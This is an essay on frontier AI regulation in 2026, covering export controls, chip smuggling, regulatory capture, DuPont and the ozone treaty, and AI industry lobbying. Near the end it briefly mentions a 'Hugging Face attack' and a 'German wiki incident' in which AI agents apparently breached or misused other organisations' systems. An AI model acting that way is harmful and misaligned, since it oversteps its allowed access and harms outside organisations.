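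The article and the essay are part of a constitutional argument about American states. Courts may strike down a state law that in practice governs business in other states, so a rule that developers cannot confine to one state is easier to challenge, even though it is hard to escape. SB 53 is safer from such a challenge than a limit on training would be, because a developer can comply by publishing documents and following its own framework. Still, DLA Piper points out that information published for California or New York is available in other states, and thinks the two states' laws could together create a national standard.

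There is some evidence of a Brussels effect in AI. Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and their safety frameworks generally describe one set of precautions for the whole company. South Korea's AI law also resembles the AI Act in places. But American developers had begun writing these frameworks before the Act applied to them, so Europe did not cause all of this. Apple and Meta have also divided their products by region when they could.

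The most dramatic worldwide effect of a national restriction so far came from the US export controls imposed in June on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

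Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order and obeyed it the same day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A government can therefore impose a very costly restriction within hours on a developer based in its country. The EU has few leading developers, so it has to rely on foreign developers wanting to sell there.

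### When one rival is exempt

A national law usually leaves at least one competitor unrestricted. In the two-developer race described earlier, each company gained 1 by deploying a risky product whatever its rival did, so an expected penalty of 1.5 made both hold back. Now suppose a third company, based abroad, always deploys.

If the law keeps the foreign company's product out of the home market, the two home companies lose few customers to it. Breaking the rule is still worth about 1 to each of them, less than the penalty of 1.5, so they still do better by obeying. If customers can easily switch to the foreign product, the home companies lose more by obeying. Breaking the rule might then be worth 2 to each, and the same penalty would no longer deter them.

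The legislature could raise the penalty to 2.5, and both companies would obey again. But they would lose business to a foreign rival, and both might prefer to have no law. In the original race, the law made them better off, so they had some reason to support it. An exempt rival can remove that reason, in which case the companies would obey only because of the penalty and could lobby for repeal.

Few customers will switch to a foreign model that is two years behind, but many might switch to one that is two months behind. Amodei's plan to deny chips to autocracies while regulating companies in democracies follows this logic, because a country that slows its rivals can adopt stricter rules at home with less risk of losing customers to them.

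### Chips as the hardest test

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This is a binding restriction on an extremely useful product, and both sellers and buyers want to get round it.

Some of the avoidance was legal. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to fall just outside the 2022 limits by giving it slower links to other chips. American officials closed that gap a year later, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The controls also did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries.

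Smuggling is harder to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply. For comparison, an American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. Grunewald and Fist also noted that the American agency enforcing the controls had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a major smuggling route, so the leaks partly reflect how little the government spent on stopping them.

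Despite the smuggling, China still had far less computing power for AI than the United States. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, the United States had about three-quarters and China about 15 percent. China might have lagged even without the controls, but Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

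If Schneier is right about how small the American lead is, the controls have held back China's hardware much more than the abilities of its models. More efficient training and distillation both help a developer with fewer chips catch up, although it will still struggle to run as many copies of a model or as many experiments. Someone who wanted the controls to stop China from making powerful AI would call them a failure, but someone who wanted them to make that work slower and more expensive could reasonably disagree.

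The US government also loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than any China could then legally buy, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. This supports the usefulness argument better than smuggling does, because the government relaxed its own rule for money. But it did not extend the permission to Nvidia's newest chips, and it could withdraw it.

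### Do governments repeat the race?

A law can stop companies from undercutting one another, but no higher authority can stop the United States and China from doing the same. Each country might want both to be careful but fear being the only one that is. On this argument, national law only shifts the original problem from companies to countries, and governments will eventually drop restrictions for the same reason that developers dropped isolation. Schneier thinks AI regulation would have to be global, and that this "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world".

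The June order gave other countries a reason to develop their own AI faster. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians across Europe calling for AI that Washington could not switch off. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety before competitive AI. The European Commission had already proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. An American restriction meant to protect security may therefore have created more competitors. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, objected that talk of being left behind benefits the companies that sell the technology, and suggested smaller models and alliances instead.

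Governments have tools that companies lack. A chief executive who wants to slow down cannot inspect a rival's data centre, and may break competition law by agreeing with rivals on a common pace. A government can send inspectors under a treaty, use spies and satellites, and offer trade concessions in return for restraint on AI. It can also make its own companies comply with an agreement, as Anthropic's obedience in June showed.

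Arms control provides evidence for both sides. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

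AI resembles missiles in that the largest training runs need big, power-hungry data centres that are hard to hide. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of it. Software is more like biology, since a small team can work on better training methods out of sight, and each improvement reduces how much hardware a cheat would need to hide.

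Neither government has accepted inspections of this kind. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization promoted by China, but The Next Web found it short on specifics. Governments have so far used their power over AI companies mainly against each other. For example, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China's veto of the Manus sale "mirrors U.S. export controls". The two countries could use the same powers to enforce a joint limit, but each would first have to believe the other was complying.

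## Do large developers' own interests make restrictions last?

Large AI developers have sometimes asked governments to regulate them, which casts doubt on the usefulness argument's assumption that companies will work to remove any restriction. If the biggest developers benefit from a rule, they have little reason to lobby for its repeal, and it could last for decades. But they may support only rules that barely restrict them.

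### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler's classic economics paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. When Stigler wrote, for example, the American airline regulator had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. An industry often gets its way because each company has a lot at stake, while each customer loses only a little and seldom organises. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for cases where a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

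Established AI developers could benefit from a law in several ways. Compliance costs could burden them less than their smaller competitors. If complying cost every developer $20 million a year, to use an invented figure, a company with $30 billion in sales would spend 0.07 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend 20 percent. A single federal law could also replace differing state rules. A company that meets an official standard may also find it easier to defend itself in court and to reassure nervous customers such as hospitals.

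Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that such companies often have idealistic allies. His article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists did so on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because the bans closed their legal competition for a day. Yandle later argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group want it. In AI, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from a rule. One company can be both, so the fact that a developer would gain from a law does not show that the law is bad or that the developer's fears are insincere.

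### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent most of the next twelve years resisting restrictions, then backed international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, about three weeks after it told three senators that the evidence did not justify doing so. Governments later tightened the treaty several times.

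Historians dispute DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from substitutes, which could not compete with cheap CFCs until governments restricted CFCs. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubted the popular story that DuPont had substitutes ready. The company had cut back its research on them around 1980 and still needed years to bring them to market. The science had also become more alarming, and DuPont faced the prospect of an American law that would restrict it but not its European competitors.

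All of these motives could have operated at once. The threat of a law came before DuPont's support, so self-interest is a better explanation for why the ozone rules lasted than for how they began. DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, because they made up only about 2 percent of its sales.

### What AI developers have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, and suggested exempting smaller companies. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI then opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law.

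Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It proposed defining these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the attack well but might not cover the German wiki incident, where OpenAI's agents stole nothing. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules, so complying would have been easier for it than for a rival that had done nothing.

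Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal duties that go beyond the laws of California and New York, including regular risk reports and independent evaluation. It said any federal override of state law should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

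The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was much easier on developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Hashim explains that officials would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

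Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. But he praised the draft's provisions on security and containment failures, and noted that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic earlier in the year. Officials had shut down Anthropic's models in June, so the company had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" and, after the criticism, promised to revise the section on overriding state laws.

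### Amodei's November plan

In November Amodei asked for considerably more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what his proposed legislation would contain:

1. A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations, with government power to block a release or even internal training.
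3. Evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

One possible speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei suggested that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had adopted 14 days on its own. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January, without a law requiring it, to improve its security and alignment. But its standing rule was still much weaker than the one it was prepared to see imposed on everyone.

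David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". His alternative, which he had set out in September, was for product liability to discipline developers instead of a government approval system, and for companies that wanted to slow down to do so without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considered the fears about AI a "panic".

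Supporters of strict laws can share his suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that governments need AI expertise "not owned by AI companies".

Amodei's defence is that a voluntary system fails if even one company defects. He had also written in September that Anthropic had long supported regulation despite accusations of capture. His plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own products and training, which a company that only wanted to protect its sales would be unlikely to request. Unlike the airlines, which gained from protection against newcomers, a developer can also gain from a law that excludes no one. Both companies in the two-developer race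 gained when a large enough penalty made them hold back.

How much the charge of capture applies depends on the details of the pacing rules, and Amodei proposed two kinds that would affect the leading company differently. A law limiting every company to the same rate of progress would preserve the current leader's lead, and Anthropic was arguably the leader. A waiting period for much stronger models would instead restrict the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up.

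The timing partly fits the DuPont story. By the end of November, Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. However, Amodei had called for a slower pace before the election, and Cohen expected the Trump administration to veto any new regulation.

### The political money

The industry has also paid for a campaign against strict rules. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The network and its affiliates said they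 had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections, while Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

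The largest totals include money from both sides, so they overstate the spending against regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated groups. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats also came from both networks. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both networks accept some safeguards and differ most over whether federal law should override state law.

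Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

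These results are evidence, though not proof, against the idea that money automatically neutralises regulation. Sledge describes the strategy as punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding allies in both parties. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might avoid writing a similar law, and election results would not show it.

Companies also lobby people already in office. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, Anthropic $3.53 million, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums cover lobbying on many subjects, so they do not measure opposition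 to AI safety rules. They are also tiny for companies of this size, which could easily spend more if a law threatened their main products.

### Do the thresholds protect small companies?

Under a revenue threshold like SB 53's $500 million, the start-up in the earlier example would pay nothing, while a company that had just reached the threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue. This greatly weakens the argument that such laws keep out competitors. A critic can still object that the cost begins just as a new company becomes large enough to challenge the leaders, but 4 percent is unlikely to stop a company that is growing fast.

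Thresholds based on computing power are more controversial. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern is reasonable, because a fixed amount of computing power becomes cheaper every year. But training methods also improve, so a model trained with 10^25 operations may later be as dangerous as a much larger one is now. A regulator that could update the threshold would help with both problems.

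Exemptions also have drawbacks. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would escape most of SB 53's duties, even if its models were very dangerous. And although sparing small competitors makes a law fairer, large developers gain less from it and so, on Yandle's theory, have less reason to defend it.

### Does incumbent support make a rule last?

The airlines' protection lasted forty years, which is good evidence that a rule can last for decades when established companies benefit from it. But Congress began dismantling it in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines. Companies can lobby against repeal, but legislators decide, and in this case lower fares mattered more to them than the airlines' objections.

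AI developers are also less reliable supporters than the airlines were. OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times since 2023, and its president helps fund a network that supports lighter rules. Their support may become steadier once developers have paid for evaluators and monitoring, because repeal would let newcomers avoid that expense. DuPont had a similar interest in the CFC ban once it had invested in substitutes.

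Even when developers' support is steady, it can keep a weak law in place, which is poor evidence that a strong one would last. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and left any stricter standard to Congress. If it had passed, developers could have defended it for years as a ceiling on regulation.

The second claim, that rules last only while they put little burden on established companies, fits the AI laws passed so far. Developers have backed disclosure and their own safety frameworks, while in the United States the government's power to block a model is still only a proposal. But the claim doesn't hold for all regulation. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a medicine works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, yet it is still in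 force. Patients wanted protection after the thalidomide disaster, and every competitor had to meet the same standard.

Isolation would be harder to sustain than the restrictions on CFCs. A law that kept chatbots and agents offline would damage the main product of every leading developer, and none of them sells a substitute that would gain customers from the ban, as DuPont's refrigerants did. Some people would support such a law on principle, but hardly anyone would profit from it, so it would depend on lasting public support. A law requiring secure isolation during testing has better prospects. Developers already want their sandboxes to hold, and OpenAI has asked California to require stronger controls on models in development.
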